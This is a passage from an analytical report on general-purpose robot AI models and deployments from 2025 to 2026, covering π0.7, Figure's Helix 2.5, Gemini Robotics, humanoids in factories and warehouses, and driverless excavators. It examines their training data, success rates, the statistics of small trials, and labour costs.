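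For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators steered the same arms through the same task, with three attempts each and no practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. (That rate isn't possible with 30 attempts, but it matches 25 successes out of 31.) With so few attempts, the operators' true success rate could be roughly 63% to 90%, and Ai and colleagues do not give the number of attempts behind the robot's 80%. The operators were also new to folding on these arms, so the result shows that the model matched skilled people using unfamiliar equipment. It provides little evidence of how the robot compares with someone folding by hand.

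π0.7 also did about as well as models that Physical Intelligence had trained for one task each. The tasks included making espresso, building cardboard boxes and folding various clothes. It completed more boxes and more difficult laundry per hour than the specialised models, and it matched others at peeling vegetables, slicing a zucchini and replacing a bin bag. In the 2010s, generality usually cost a robot some performance, so this is an important result. However, the specialised models were the company's own earlier ones, and π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of them at work.

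On tasks it had trained on, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time. On new tasks, or new combinations of task and robot, it succeeded 60–80% of the time. With that success rate, the hypothetical robot from the first section, handling 90 units an hour, would need a person every two to three minutes. Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure which tasks were really new, because such a large data set may contain similar actions under other names.

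The robot could not do longer new tasks from one instruction, but a person could talk it through them by telling it to open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato and so on. The team then trained the planning model on these spoken steps, so nobody had to steer the arms to teach the robot. Afterwards, it did the tasks about as well on its own as it had with coaching.

### Where the training data come from

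| Source | Amounts used | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People steering robots | About 10,000 hours for π0; about 20,000 for LingBot-VLA | Slow to collect, and usually no faster or better than the operator |
| Video of people | 20,000 hours for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7; 38 million clips for GR-2 | No record of robot movements or of forces |
| Simulation | 780,000 runs for GR00T N1; 7.2 million for Qwen-VLA | Cloth, friction and contact behave differently in reality |
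| The robot's own attempts | Tests and practice runs of earlier models, for π0.7 | Needs a model that already works fairly well |

All these amounts except π0.7's come from Kadam and Parsa, who found that developers describe their data in incompatible units or not at all. Ten people steering robots full time would produce 20,000 hours of data in about a year. At $40 an hour, their wages would total $800,000, less than the cost of buying and installing three of the hypothetical robots. The robots they steer, the labelling and the time spent resetting scenes would cost extra.

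Video of people is much easier to collect. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has partnered with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to film people doing everyday things in them. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that its robots learned to walk through cluttered rooms to a named place, such as the fridge, from this video alone. Learning to handle objects from video is harder, because it shows where the hands went but not how hard they pressed.

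More data improves the models. LingBot-VLA's results rose steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. But variety seems to matter more than quantity, as RT-1 had already reported. π0.5 performed better in new homes as the number of homes in its training data rose, and after about 100 homes it came close to a model trained in the test homes themselves. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues removed either a random 20% of the robot data or the 20% with the most varied tasks. The model's performance on new tasks fell much further without the varied data.

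Physical Intelligence also tested which kinds of data π0.5 needed. In the table's "new objects" test, the robot had to put particular objects in a drawer, including kinds that were not in the robot data.

| Training data | Cleaning tasks, success | New objects, success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
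| Without data from fixed robots placed in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The model learned what things are from web data, which helped with unfamiliar objects, but it learned to handle objects mostly from robot recordings. Those recordings are the more expensive data to collect, and web data can't replace them, even though it supplied almost all the training data for language models.

Training on recordings of the customer's own work also helps. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, had already fine-tuned π0.6 on its own data. Weave reports in Physical Intelligence (2026) that interventions per load fell by half when Physical Intelligence also included that data in the general training. This favours developers that already have many robots at work.

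Some of the apparent progress may come from better training methods. SimVLA, a model with half a billion parameters, matched much larger ones on standard tests after its developers standardised the training procedure. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

### Learning by practice

A model that copies people has trouble becoming faster or more reliable than they are. Reinforcement learning gets round this by letting the robot practise and learn from the results. In a method that Physical Intelligence published in November 2025, a network estimates at each moment how well an attempt is likely to turn out. A movement gets a good mark if the estimate then improves more than expected, and a poor mark otherwise. The robot model trains on demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' corrections, together with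 these marks. After training, the user asks it for movements with good marks. This works like π0.7's quality labels, except that a network assigns the marks.

On the hardest of the laundry, espresso and box tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. A robot that fails 10% of the time would still need almost seven such halvings to succeed 99.9% of the time. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence published a separate technique that extracts what it calls an "RL token" from a VLA so that the robot can learn quickly while it practises. A few hours of data raised throughput on precise tasks.

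### Does dexterity need touch?

Almost none of the data described so far records touch. In September 2025 Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued that this will defeat the attempt to teach humanoid robots general manual skill. His argument runs as follows:

1. Learning from raw data has succeeded with speech, images and text. In each case, engineers first put the signal into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, a technique that came from telephone engineering.
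2. Those techniques existed because people had long wanted to record speech, pictures and writing and send them elsewhere. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she needs four times as long.
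4. Video contains no touch, and the operators who steer robots feel very little of what the robot touches. So the recordings lack information that the skill requires.

Brooks concluded that the idea of humanoids matching people at manual jobs within decades was "pure fantasy thinking". He has a commercial interest in this view because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. The companies whose results count against his view also have a commercial interest.

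Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point reply to Brooks, so the best answer is what robots have done since. Brooks cited his colleague Benjie Holson's list of household challenges, which included hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported that it had solved a series of them by fine-tuning its latest model. π0.7 then made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a T-shirt the right way out and drove through a self-closing door without fine-tuning. It takes camera images, joint positions and text as input, but no touch data, so a wrist camera can evidently make up for some of the missing sense of touch. Google's Gemini Robotics 2 has since tied knots and sealed a zip-lock bag with a five-fingered hand (Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

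These results refute the strongest reading of Brooks's claim, that robots cannot learn dexterous tasks from pictures, but they don't refute much of the rest. Holson pointed out that folding laundry needs little force and tolerates errors of one to three centimetres. In the shirt test of π0.7, a fold counted as aligned if it was within five inches (13 centimetres), although the shirt also had to score full marks for its final appearance. Pushing a tight connector into place, or picking an apple without bruising it, leaves much less room for error. The match film can support either side, because the woman lit the match without feeling in her fingertips but took four times as long. A robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed needs very cheap integration or very long hours to pay for itself.

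### Programming and testing

These models reduce the cost of programming more than any other cost. Parada says that a Google model that runs on the robot's own computer adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If each example took a minute to record, an operator and a helper could record 200 for under $300 in wages. Several research models have learned a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations. Physical Intelligence has gone further towards selling this as a service. Since October 2026, users of its trial programme have been able to upload recordings, fine-tune a model and run it over the internet.

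Google's claim is about how much effort adaptation takes, and the announcement gives no success rates for the adapted robots. Only selected testers can use its on-device model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), so few outsiders can check the claim. An engineer also still has to connect the robot to conveyors, machines and stock systems for each new job.

Testing may become the larger cost. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 units, a firm needs it to complete about 3,000 units in a row without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 90 units an hour, this takes 33 hours, roughly ten times as long as recording the examples. The firm should also repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

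The models save the most money where jobs change often. If the firm replaced everything except the arm after two years, the hypothetical robot would have to handle 150 units an hour to break even. If the firm could keep the cell and only record new examples, the break-even rate would return to about 90. However, the models add a computing cost. π0.7 and its planner need a data-centre processor, and the image generator uses four more.

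### Tooling

A VLA uses camera images to locate a part before the robot reaches for it, so the robot can do without some of the clamps and feeders that conventional robots need. Robots running VLAs can also handle cloth, a clear advance on the Tesla robot that could not pick up fibreglass mats. The robots in the π0.7 experiments did all their tasks with plain two-fingered grippers. Ultra, whose warehouse robots run on Physical Intelligence's models, says its machines fit into existing packing stations.

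Heavy, slippery or very precise work will still need special tools. Better software does not make a small gripper strong enough to lift a steel beam, for example. Brooks notes that the German firm Schunk sells over 1,000 kinds of two-fingered gripper, which suggests that the shape of the hand depends heavily on the job.

### Variation between sites

The results in unseen homes are strong evidence that these models handle variation better than earlier robots. Shimizu's first spraying robot relied on evenly spaced beams, and Monumental's vision system failed on black bricks. π0.7 works in kitchens whose layout nobody has measured, although its success rate falls when the task is new.

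The evidence comes mostly from homes, laboratories, laundries and warehouses, which have level floors and familiar objects. A muddy trench or a half-built ceiling may differ from the training data far more than one kitchen differs from another. Recordings from building sites would probably help, since varied data improved the models so much, but somebody would have to put robots there to collect them.

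### Setup on each site

The records of SSR-2, Shimizu's second spraying robot, allow an estimate of the time a general model would have saved. For 100 units, hand spraying took 112 hours and the robot took 113, including 36 hours of teaching. A model that needed no teaching would have cut the robot's total to 77 hours, 31% less than hand spraying. That total would still have included 15 hours of transport and 26 of finishing by hand.

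A robot that finds its work by camera also needs less levelling and calibration than the painting robot TAMIR did, but it still needs power, materials, a clear path, and a lift or crane to reach the next floor.

### Safety approval

Learned models make approval harder in one respect, because an assessor has no complete list of movements to check. The assessor can watch a conventional robot's whole path and fence it off, but a VLA computes a new movement each time, starting from random numbers.

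Google's reasoning model detects people nearby and can trigger a safe stop if they come too close, and Google has published a test of whether the model refuses unsafe actions. These features are useful, but a good test score doesn't guarantee safety, so a firm will probably still want a fence or a separate sensor that stops the arm whatever the model does. Sa and colleagues list safety certification among the problems still to solve. There is little sign yet that these models reduce the cost of safety.

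### Speed

Many of the old single-task robots were faster than people, but the new general-purpose ones are often slower. Parada acknowledges that Google's robots still need to get faster. Overlapping action chunks remove the pauses, and practice helps a good deal, but Ai and colleagues report successes per hour only relative to their own earlier models, so their results don't show how the robots compare with a human worker.

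Lower integration costs allow a slower robot to pay for itself. If integration cost $20,000, the hypothetical robot could be 10% slower than a worker and still recover its cost, provided it needed no more of the attendant's time than before.

### Wear

Motors, gears and gripper pads wear out whatever software controls them. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, which is a problem for any plan that depends on humanlike hands. Two-fingered grippers last much longer, and most VLAs can work with them.

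Transferring skills between robots saves money only indirectly. If it works as well as it did in the shirt test, a firm can record its examples on light, cheap arms and then run the job on sturdier ones. The firm could also replace a worn-out arm with a different make without paying for all the programming again.

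## How general-purpose robots perform outside the laboratory, 2025 and 2026

By late 2026 several developers had tried general-purpose robots in unfamiliar homes, car plants and warehouses. They measured nearly all of the results themselves, and they often published a success rate without the number of attempts, the pace of work or the amount of human help. Epoch AI, a research institute, rates autonomous robots task by task on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer to new places and objects. Good published figures for all four exist for hardly any deployment.

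### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, ran one of the better-documented tests. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robots were doing chores without any new training. The robots ran a new model called Helix 2.5. They had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed.

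*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) reproduces Figure's counts and rules. The robot got no partial credit, so a folded towel that missed the basket counted as a failure. It had one minute for each toy, three minutes for each towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

| Chore | Without human-behaviour data | Helix 2.5 | Implied success per item |
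| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% |
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% |
| Bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% |
| All | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the first total, but the counts come to 8.3%.)

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes items succeed or fail independently and that a chore consists of 14 toys, four towels, or two pillows and two duvet corners. Under these assumptions, a robot that clears the whole floor 40% of the time still puts away about 94% of the toys. Most parents would be happy with 13 toys out of 14, so the strict scoring probably understates how useful the robot is for this chore. However, the failures also include any trial that someone had to stop for safety, which is much worse than leaving a toy under the sofa.

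"Zero-shot" here applies only to the homes and objects. Figure had trained the model on each chore with recordings from other places, and used a separate version for each one. It bought the toys, towels and bedding for the test in advance, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of them appeared in the chore recordings. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces were those already in the homes.

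The human-behaviour data came from Index, Figure's large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Both models in the table had the same design and trained on the same chore recordings, but only one had first trained on Index. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the model trained on it had mostly seen people doing other things.

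The comparison model was a weak baseline, though. It started from random weights and trained only on the chore recordings, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on images and text. The test therefore shows that video of people helps a great deal compared with no general training, but not whether it helps more than web images or recordings of other robots would. Comparing Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 is more useful to a buyer. Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it, while Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in 30 homes that were not in its training data, with half as much chore data.

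Figure also trained four models on growing portions of Index, the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly as the data grew, and Figure could forecast the error of the model trained on the most data from the errors of the other three. That does not make it possible to predict how many chores a robot will finish, because a small drop in prediction error could bring a large gain in success or almost none.

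Other people in the industry deny that the robot generalises at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That seems too harsh, since the robot succeeded 237 times in homes it had not trained in. But the test covered only three chores, and all the homes were in one region. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) points out that rented homes lack much of the mess of lived-in ones, such as Lego bricks on the carpet and charging cables in the sofa.

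In Figure's video, the robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels (智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026)). A person might fold the towels in about one minute. In the living room, people helped by handing the robot its basket. When the robot missed its grip on the last toy, it tried again from another angle without help.

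### Google's laboratory tests

Google's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, succeeded in 92% of trials at unscrewing a light bulb but in only 36% at screwing one in. Removing a bulb only requires gripping and turning, because the threads are already engaged, whereas the robot has to line up the threads before it can screw a bulb in, mostly by sight and with little room for error. Connectors, bolts and pipe fittings, which are common in assembly work, pose the same problem.

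Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the November successor as Google's most capable VLA. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the results:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
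| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Google reported that success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and speed by 20% to 30%. The first range must describe averages over groups of tasks, since several individual tasks rose from zero. These gains are very large for one new version, but only two of the seven tasks reached a success rate above 90%. The robot still failed to fold trousers 60% of the time, so it is a long way from being useful in a laundry.

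Google also added a mechanism that adjusts the robot's movements as it works to keep it away from hazards. The mechanism raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. These increases are hard to use without the starting rates, because a 43% rise could take a robot from 60% to 86% or from 2% to 3%. Factory managers would want to know how many hours the robot works between unwanted contacts with people.

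### What 20 trials can show

Robot developers often test a task 10 or 20 times, because somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. A robot that succeeds 15 times in 20 has a measured success rate of 75%, but its rate over thousands of attempts could be quite different.

The plausible range is the set of true rates that could easily have produced 15 successes. If the true rate is *p*, the number of successes in *n* trials averages *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average.

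- At a true rate of 53%, the average is 10.6 successes and the standard deviation is 2.2. Fifteen is then 1.96 standard deviations above the average.
- At 89%, the average is 17.8 and the standard deviation 1.4. Fifteen is then 1.96 standard deviations below it.

True rates between roughly 53% and 89% are compatible with the test. A second robot that scored 18 out of 20 would have a range of 70% to 97%, which overlaps the first, so the test could not reliably show which robot is better. Narrowing the range takes many more trials, and even with 150 successes in 200 it is still 69% to 80%.

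By the same method, Helix 2.5's true rate in the household test was between 52% and 61%, and the rate for the model without Index was between 6% and 11%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The real ranges are a little wider, because Figure ran about 14 trials per home for each model, and an awkward bed or a dark room could spoil several trials in the same home.

### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

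The result that drew most attention in November came from a different test, which had one task. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, sorted parts on working car production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line would need them. One Google model kept track of the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time.

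The 96% applies only to this job, not to the 200 laboratory tasks. Google called the trial a proof of concept and did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. The true rate could be anywhere from 87% to 99% if the robot made 50 attempts, or from 95% to 97% if it made 1,000.

Suppose the robot handles one part every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour, and each container holds ten parts:

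| Parts handled correctly | Average time between failures | Containers with no mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | about 12 minutes | 66% |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 90% |
| 99.9% | about 8 hours | 99% |

At a 96% success rate, one person supervising five such robots would face a failure every two and a half minutes. Some failures may not need a person, because the robot can pick up a dropped bracket and try again. A bracket in the wrong slot is harder to deal with because the robot may not notice it. The mistake then turns up at the assembly line, where it costs more and leaves a worker who has to fit ten parts with a container that is of little use.

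Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, said that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved the model and that it lost little performance when moved to the real line. That is encouraging, because conventional robots often need a long adjustment period in a plant. But a few weeks is much longer than the few hours Google quotes for adapting its on-device model to a new robot. If two engineers at $100 an hour each spent three weeks on the task, their time would cost $24,000, and the plant might have to pay that again when its parts changed.

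### Long runs

A long test catches faults that a short one misses, such as a gripper pad that wears smooth or a camera that loses its alignment. In 2025 the Californian start-up Dyna Robotics had a robot fold napkins for 24 hours. It folded more than 850 without human help, at around 60% of a person's speed. About 99.4% were folded successfully, so about five failed. Based on that relative speed, a person would fold about 470 in an eight-hour shift, so the robot produced about 1.8 times as much in 24 hours as one worker would in a shift.

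The robot ran unattended successfully, but napkins made this easier. They are flat and all alike, they stay on one table, and a badly folded one does almost no harm. The robot did not need to fetch anything or handle a new kind of cloth. A restaurant with only two hours of napkin folding a day would also gain little from a machine whose advantage is that it can run all night.

In *RL-100*, Lei and colleagues (2025), an academic team, aimed for perfect reliability on short tasks, including pouring, folding cloth, unscrewing and making orange juice. They trained robots first on demonstrations and then through practice on the real equipment. The robots succeeded in 1,000 of 1,000 episodes, often working at least as fast as the people who had steered them for the demonstrations. The juice robot also served passers-by for about seven hours without a failure.

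Even 1,000 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. At one part every 30 seconds, a 0.3% rate would mean a failure about every three hours. But the 1,000 episodes cover several tasks, and the longest clean run on a single task was 250, which allows a failure rate of up to 1.2%. When the researchers changed the surroundings or the physical properties of the objects without retraining, success fell to about 90%. Practice can make a robot very reliable at a task, but the robot loses much of that reliability when conditions change.

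According to 腾讯科技, Helix 02 did logistics work autonomously for 200 hours after learning from data collected at the same site. The run was much longer than Dyna's but, like Dyna's, took place in a familiar location. Running time also doesn't measure how many items the robot dropped or misplaced.

Short videos are even weaker evidence. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes without human intervention. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* counts 61 consecutive actions and notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts. If each action worked 95% of the time, the robot would complete the sequence about once in 23 tries, so a crew could film a success in an afternoon. At 99% per action, it would succeed more than half the time, and the video would look the same.

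### Paid work in factories and warehouses

Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture for welding. *Figure AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports daily ten-hour shifts over 11 months, more than 90,000 parts and more than 1,250 hours of running time.

The 1,250 hours equal 125 full shifts, and 11 months contain about 240 working days, so the robot ran for about half as long as it would have with a full shift every working day. It averaged 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Figure's target was three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. The robot may have spent part of its running time waiting for the line, and its first months were probably slow. Figure also aimed to place more than 99% of parts correctly and to have no interventions in a shift,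 but it has not published how many interventions occurred.

If the robot had matched a worker paid $40 an hour over those 1,250 hours, it would have saved $50,000 in labour, before the cost of the robot and the engineers who looked after it. BMW got a serious trial and Figure got months of experience in a real plant, which was presumably worth more to both companies than the labour.

The logistics company GXO has used humanoids for longer. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics, GXO sign multi-year humanoid deployment agreement* (2024) describes GXO's contract with the American robot maker Agility. Agility's robot, Digit, lifts plastic totes off small mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor at a distribution centre for the clothing brand Spanx near Atlanta. GXO pays for Digit as a service, so it does not have to buy a machine that may soon be out of date. In November 2025 Agility announced that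 Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. A person moving one every 20 seconds would have needed about 560 hours, or 14 forty-hour weeks.

GXO's work with Apptronik's Apollo was at an earlier stage. GXO described the work as a two-phase research and development programme, intended to lead to a product it could use widely. GXO had more than 130,000 staff at the time, so even a few hundred humanoids would have made little difference to its labour costs.

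Amazon, which builds robots for its own warehouses, has the most useful numbers on handling varied objects. In 2025 its researchers described a robot that uses force sensing and learned vision to push items into crowded fabric shelves. It had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse, at about the speed and packing density of people. A person stowing four items a minute would need about a year of full-time work to do the same. Amazon gave the robot the highest shelves first, so that workers didn't have to climb ladders, and the robot could leave awkward items to them. That division of work makes failures much easier to tolerate.

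Amazon's DeepFleet model is in much wider use but does an easier job. It directs the traffic of mobile robots that carry shelves and packages, and Amazon expected it to cut their travel time by 10%. Amazon announced the model in July 2025, when it had just put its millionth robot to work. These robots drive on floors that Amazon laid out for them, so DeepFleet improves robots that had already succeeded in a structured environment.

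### Homes and the remote operator

The American-Norwegian company 1X is taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. 爱范儿 reports that Neo needs a remote operator for nearly all of its more complicated actions, such as fetching water from the fridge, loading the dishwasher or folding a sweater. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot. 1X uses recordings of these sessions as training data, hoping to rely less on operators.

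The remote operator is the attendant in the cost formula. If an operator cost $20 an hour and a household used one for an hour a day, that would cost $7,300 a year, more than a third of the price of the robot. 1X may be willing to pay this for a while because it gets data in return, much as Monumental paid masons to build the corners that its first bricklaying robots could not build. Remote help also means that a stranger can see into the customer's home. The share of Neo's working time that operators supply, tracked month by month, would show whether 1X's plan is working.

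### How far each deployment has got

The table classifies each deployment by the four stages, from demonstration to a large share of a trade's hours. The figures in the labour column are based on the assumptions already given and, for BMW, on the assumption that the robot kept up with a worker.

| Deployment | Published work | One person's time | Important figures missing | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
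| Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | 31 weeks | Interventions, price | Paid pilot |
| Digit at GXO | 100,000 totes by November 2025 | 14 weeks | Number of robots, interventions | Between paid pilot and repeated sales |
| Amazon's stowing robot | 500,000 items by 2025 | 1 year | Cost per item | Pilot in the developer's own warehouse |
| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | 96% success | Unknown | Attempts, pace, duration | Demonstration on a working line |
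| Apollo at GXO | A research programme | Unknown | Any output | Demonstration |
| Neo in homes | Orders at $20,000 | Unknown | Share of work by remote operators | Early sales, with the operators doing much of the work |

Agility's Digit is the furthest along of the humanoids, because GXO signed a multi-year contract and Agility has since found other customers, including the retailer Mercado Libre. Mercedes-Benz's trial of Apptronik's robot is harder to count as a sale, since Mercedes-Benz, like Google, has invested in Apptronik. Katerra and FBR also had partners with money at stake, but those partners did not go on to place regular orders.

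A few of these totals are a year or more old, so they probably understate what these companies' robots do now. Still, a machine that saves labour on a large scale would have replaced hundreds of person-years of work, and none of these totals exceeds about one person-year.

The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments of humanoids in 2025 at about 13,000, most of them from the Chinese makers AgiBot and Unitree. Figure, Agility and Tesla shipped about 150 each. But many buyers don't use the robots for labour. Unitree's listing documents show that research and education brought in nearly three quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial customers less than a tenth. When the company went public in August 2026, its founder, Wang Xingxing, conceded that practical use would still take time.

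Universities buy humanoids to experiment on, and theme parks buy them for dance performances. Neither needs the robot to match a worker's cost per unit, so both can keep buying while humanoids remain far too slow or unreliable for a warehouse. These sales give manufacturers the volume to make robots more cheaply, which helps later industrial buyers a little.

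## Driverless excavators, 2016 to 2026

Contractors already own or rent excavators and have plenty of work for them, so a firm that wants to automate digging only has to replace the person in the cab. A firm that builds humanoids also has to find uses for a new machine. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began running excavators with no one in the cab for paying customers in the United States. A learned model controls the excavators, but they do only one job, which lacks several of the difficulties that stopped bricklaying and fruit-picking robots.

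### Soil, hydraulics and sight

To fill a bucket, an operator pushes it into the ground, drags it towards the machine, curls it and lifts. The ground's resistance varies enormously. Engineers estimate it with an equation that A. R. Reece published in 1964. Leaving out soil that sticks to the metal and any load on the surface, the force is roughly

F = w(γd²N₁ + cdN₂)

where w is the width of the bucket, d the depth of the cut, γ the weight of a cubic metre of soil, and c the soil's cohesion, meaning how strongly its grains hold together. N₁ and N₂ depend on friction and on the angle of the bucket.

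*Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2025) simulates soft soil with a cohesion of zero and hard soil with a cohesion of 105,000 pascals. If the coefficients for soil weight and cohesion in the digging-force equation are about equal, a 20-centimetre cut meets nearly 30 times as much resistance in the hard soil as in the soft. A bucket path that works well in one soil would stall the arm or leave the bucket half empty in the other.

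The ground also changes with every scoop, so the operator has to keep choosing where to dig next, as *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) points out. A buried obstacle makes this harder, because each attempt moves it, exposes more of it or covers it up again.

Hydraulic arms respond to commands after a delay that varies. Grütter and colleagues trained their controller to cope with delays of up to 1.2 seconds, during which a bucket moving at 0.6 metres a second travels 72 centimetres. The cab's rotation is the hardest movement to control, because the machine's inertia changes as the arm extends. The arm and bucket also hide the digging spot from sensors on the cab, often when the view matters most.

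### Trenches for solar farms

Older methods could still automate digging. In 1998 engineers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated an excavator that found a truck with laser scanners, chose where to dig and loaded the truck about as fast as a human operator, but the machine was never used outside research.

Built Robotics, founded in San Francisco in 2016, looked for work where a plan already specifies every cut. It sold the Exosystem, an add-on kit that used satellite positioning to make ordinary excavators dig trenches along set coordinates. The company later moved into pile driving. Solar farms became its main market, and they suit this approach well because they have long rows of identical trenches and posts on open land with few people nearby. The engineering group Bechtel used Built's excavators to dig trenches on solar projects in Texas, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators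 Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*.

Built says its systems have logged over 20,000 autonomous hours. At 1,500 hours a year per machine, that is about 13 machine-years, which is not many for a company of its age. Sacra's *Bedrock main rival to Gravis* calls the hours strong proof of a return on investment in a narrow line of work, but hours alone can't prove a return.

According to *ExT* (Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025), engineered controllers can be very accurate, but engineers have to retune them for each new excavator model, soil or task.

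### Training a model to dig

ExT, also from ETH Zurich, is an attempt to avoid the retuning. Its developers split excavation into four skills and collected recordings of each in simulation:

| Skill | Who or what produced the recordings | Recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filling the bucket | A program that had learned by trial and error in random soils | 150,000 |
| Emptying the bucket at a chosen place | A conventional motion planner | 150,000 |
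| Moving the arm to the next digging place | A conventional motion planner | 150,000 |
| Backing off after hitting something hidden | A person steering the simulated machine | 2,000 |

The recordings of digging alone equal about 15 days of continuous work. One model then learned to copy all four skills with 25 million parameters, compared with almost 5 billion in Physical Intelligence's π0.7. The excavator model's input is a short list of numbers, such as the joint positions, the forces in the arm and the height of the soil near the bucket, and it uses no camera images.

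Zhai and colleagues ran the model on a real 12-ton excavator without further training. The excavator completed six cycles of digging, swinging and dumping, averaging 36 seconds and 0.96 cubic metres each. It dug within about 11 centimetres of the target and dumped within about 7. That pace would move 96 cubic metres an hour, but the six cycles took less than four minutes in total, and the team did not time a human operator on the same job. People chose where to dig, and a simple hand-written program switched between the skills.

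The stronger result is that, in simulation, a model already trained to dig and move the arm used 1,000 recordings to learn to dump and then succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 12% for a model trained from scratch on the same recordings. Further practice in simulation also adapted the digging skill to a new bucket and to soils outside the original training range.

People have outperformed learned excavators where researchers have compared the two. In 40 trials by Grütter and colleagues, a 12-ton machine scooped up boulders with an ordinary bucket 70% of the time, against 83% for an operator. With so few trials, chance could explain the overall gap. The gap was wider on small rocks in hard soil, 50% against 80%, mostly because the bucket hid the rock from the sensors. The operator had only about 300 hours of experience, and a person had to mark each rock in the camera image before the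 machine started. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained controller that dug steel obstacles out of open ground with a real 12-ton excavator, but was still less efficient than human experts.

### Kits for existing machines

Bedrock and its Swiss rival Gravis Robotics add sensors and computers to excavators that other companies make. Former Waymo engineers founded Bedrock in 2024. Equipment World's *Autonomous Construction Equipment Startup Bedrock Robotics Lands $80M in Funding* describes Bedrock's kit as a rack on the cab roof with laser scanners, satellite positioning, motion sensors and eight cameras, plus a computer inside the cab. Bedrock says installation takes less than a day and doesn't permanently change the excavator.

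Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, describes how the excavators work:

1. A site manager sets the plan for the dig.
2. A single learned model interprets the sensor data, plans the movements and carries them out. It trained on what Bedrock calls tens of thousands of hours in the field.
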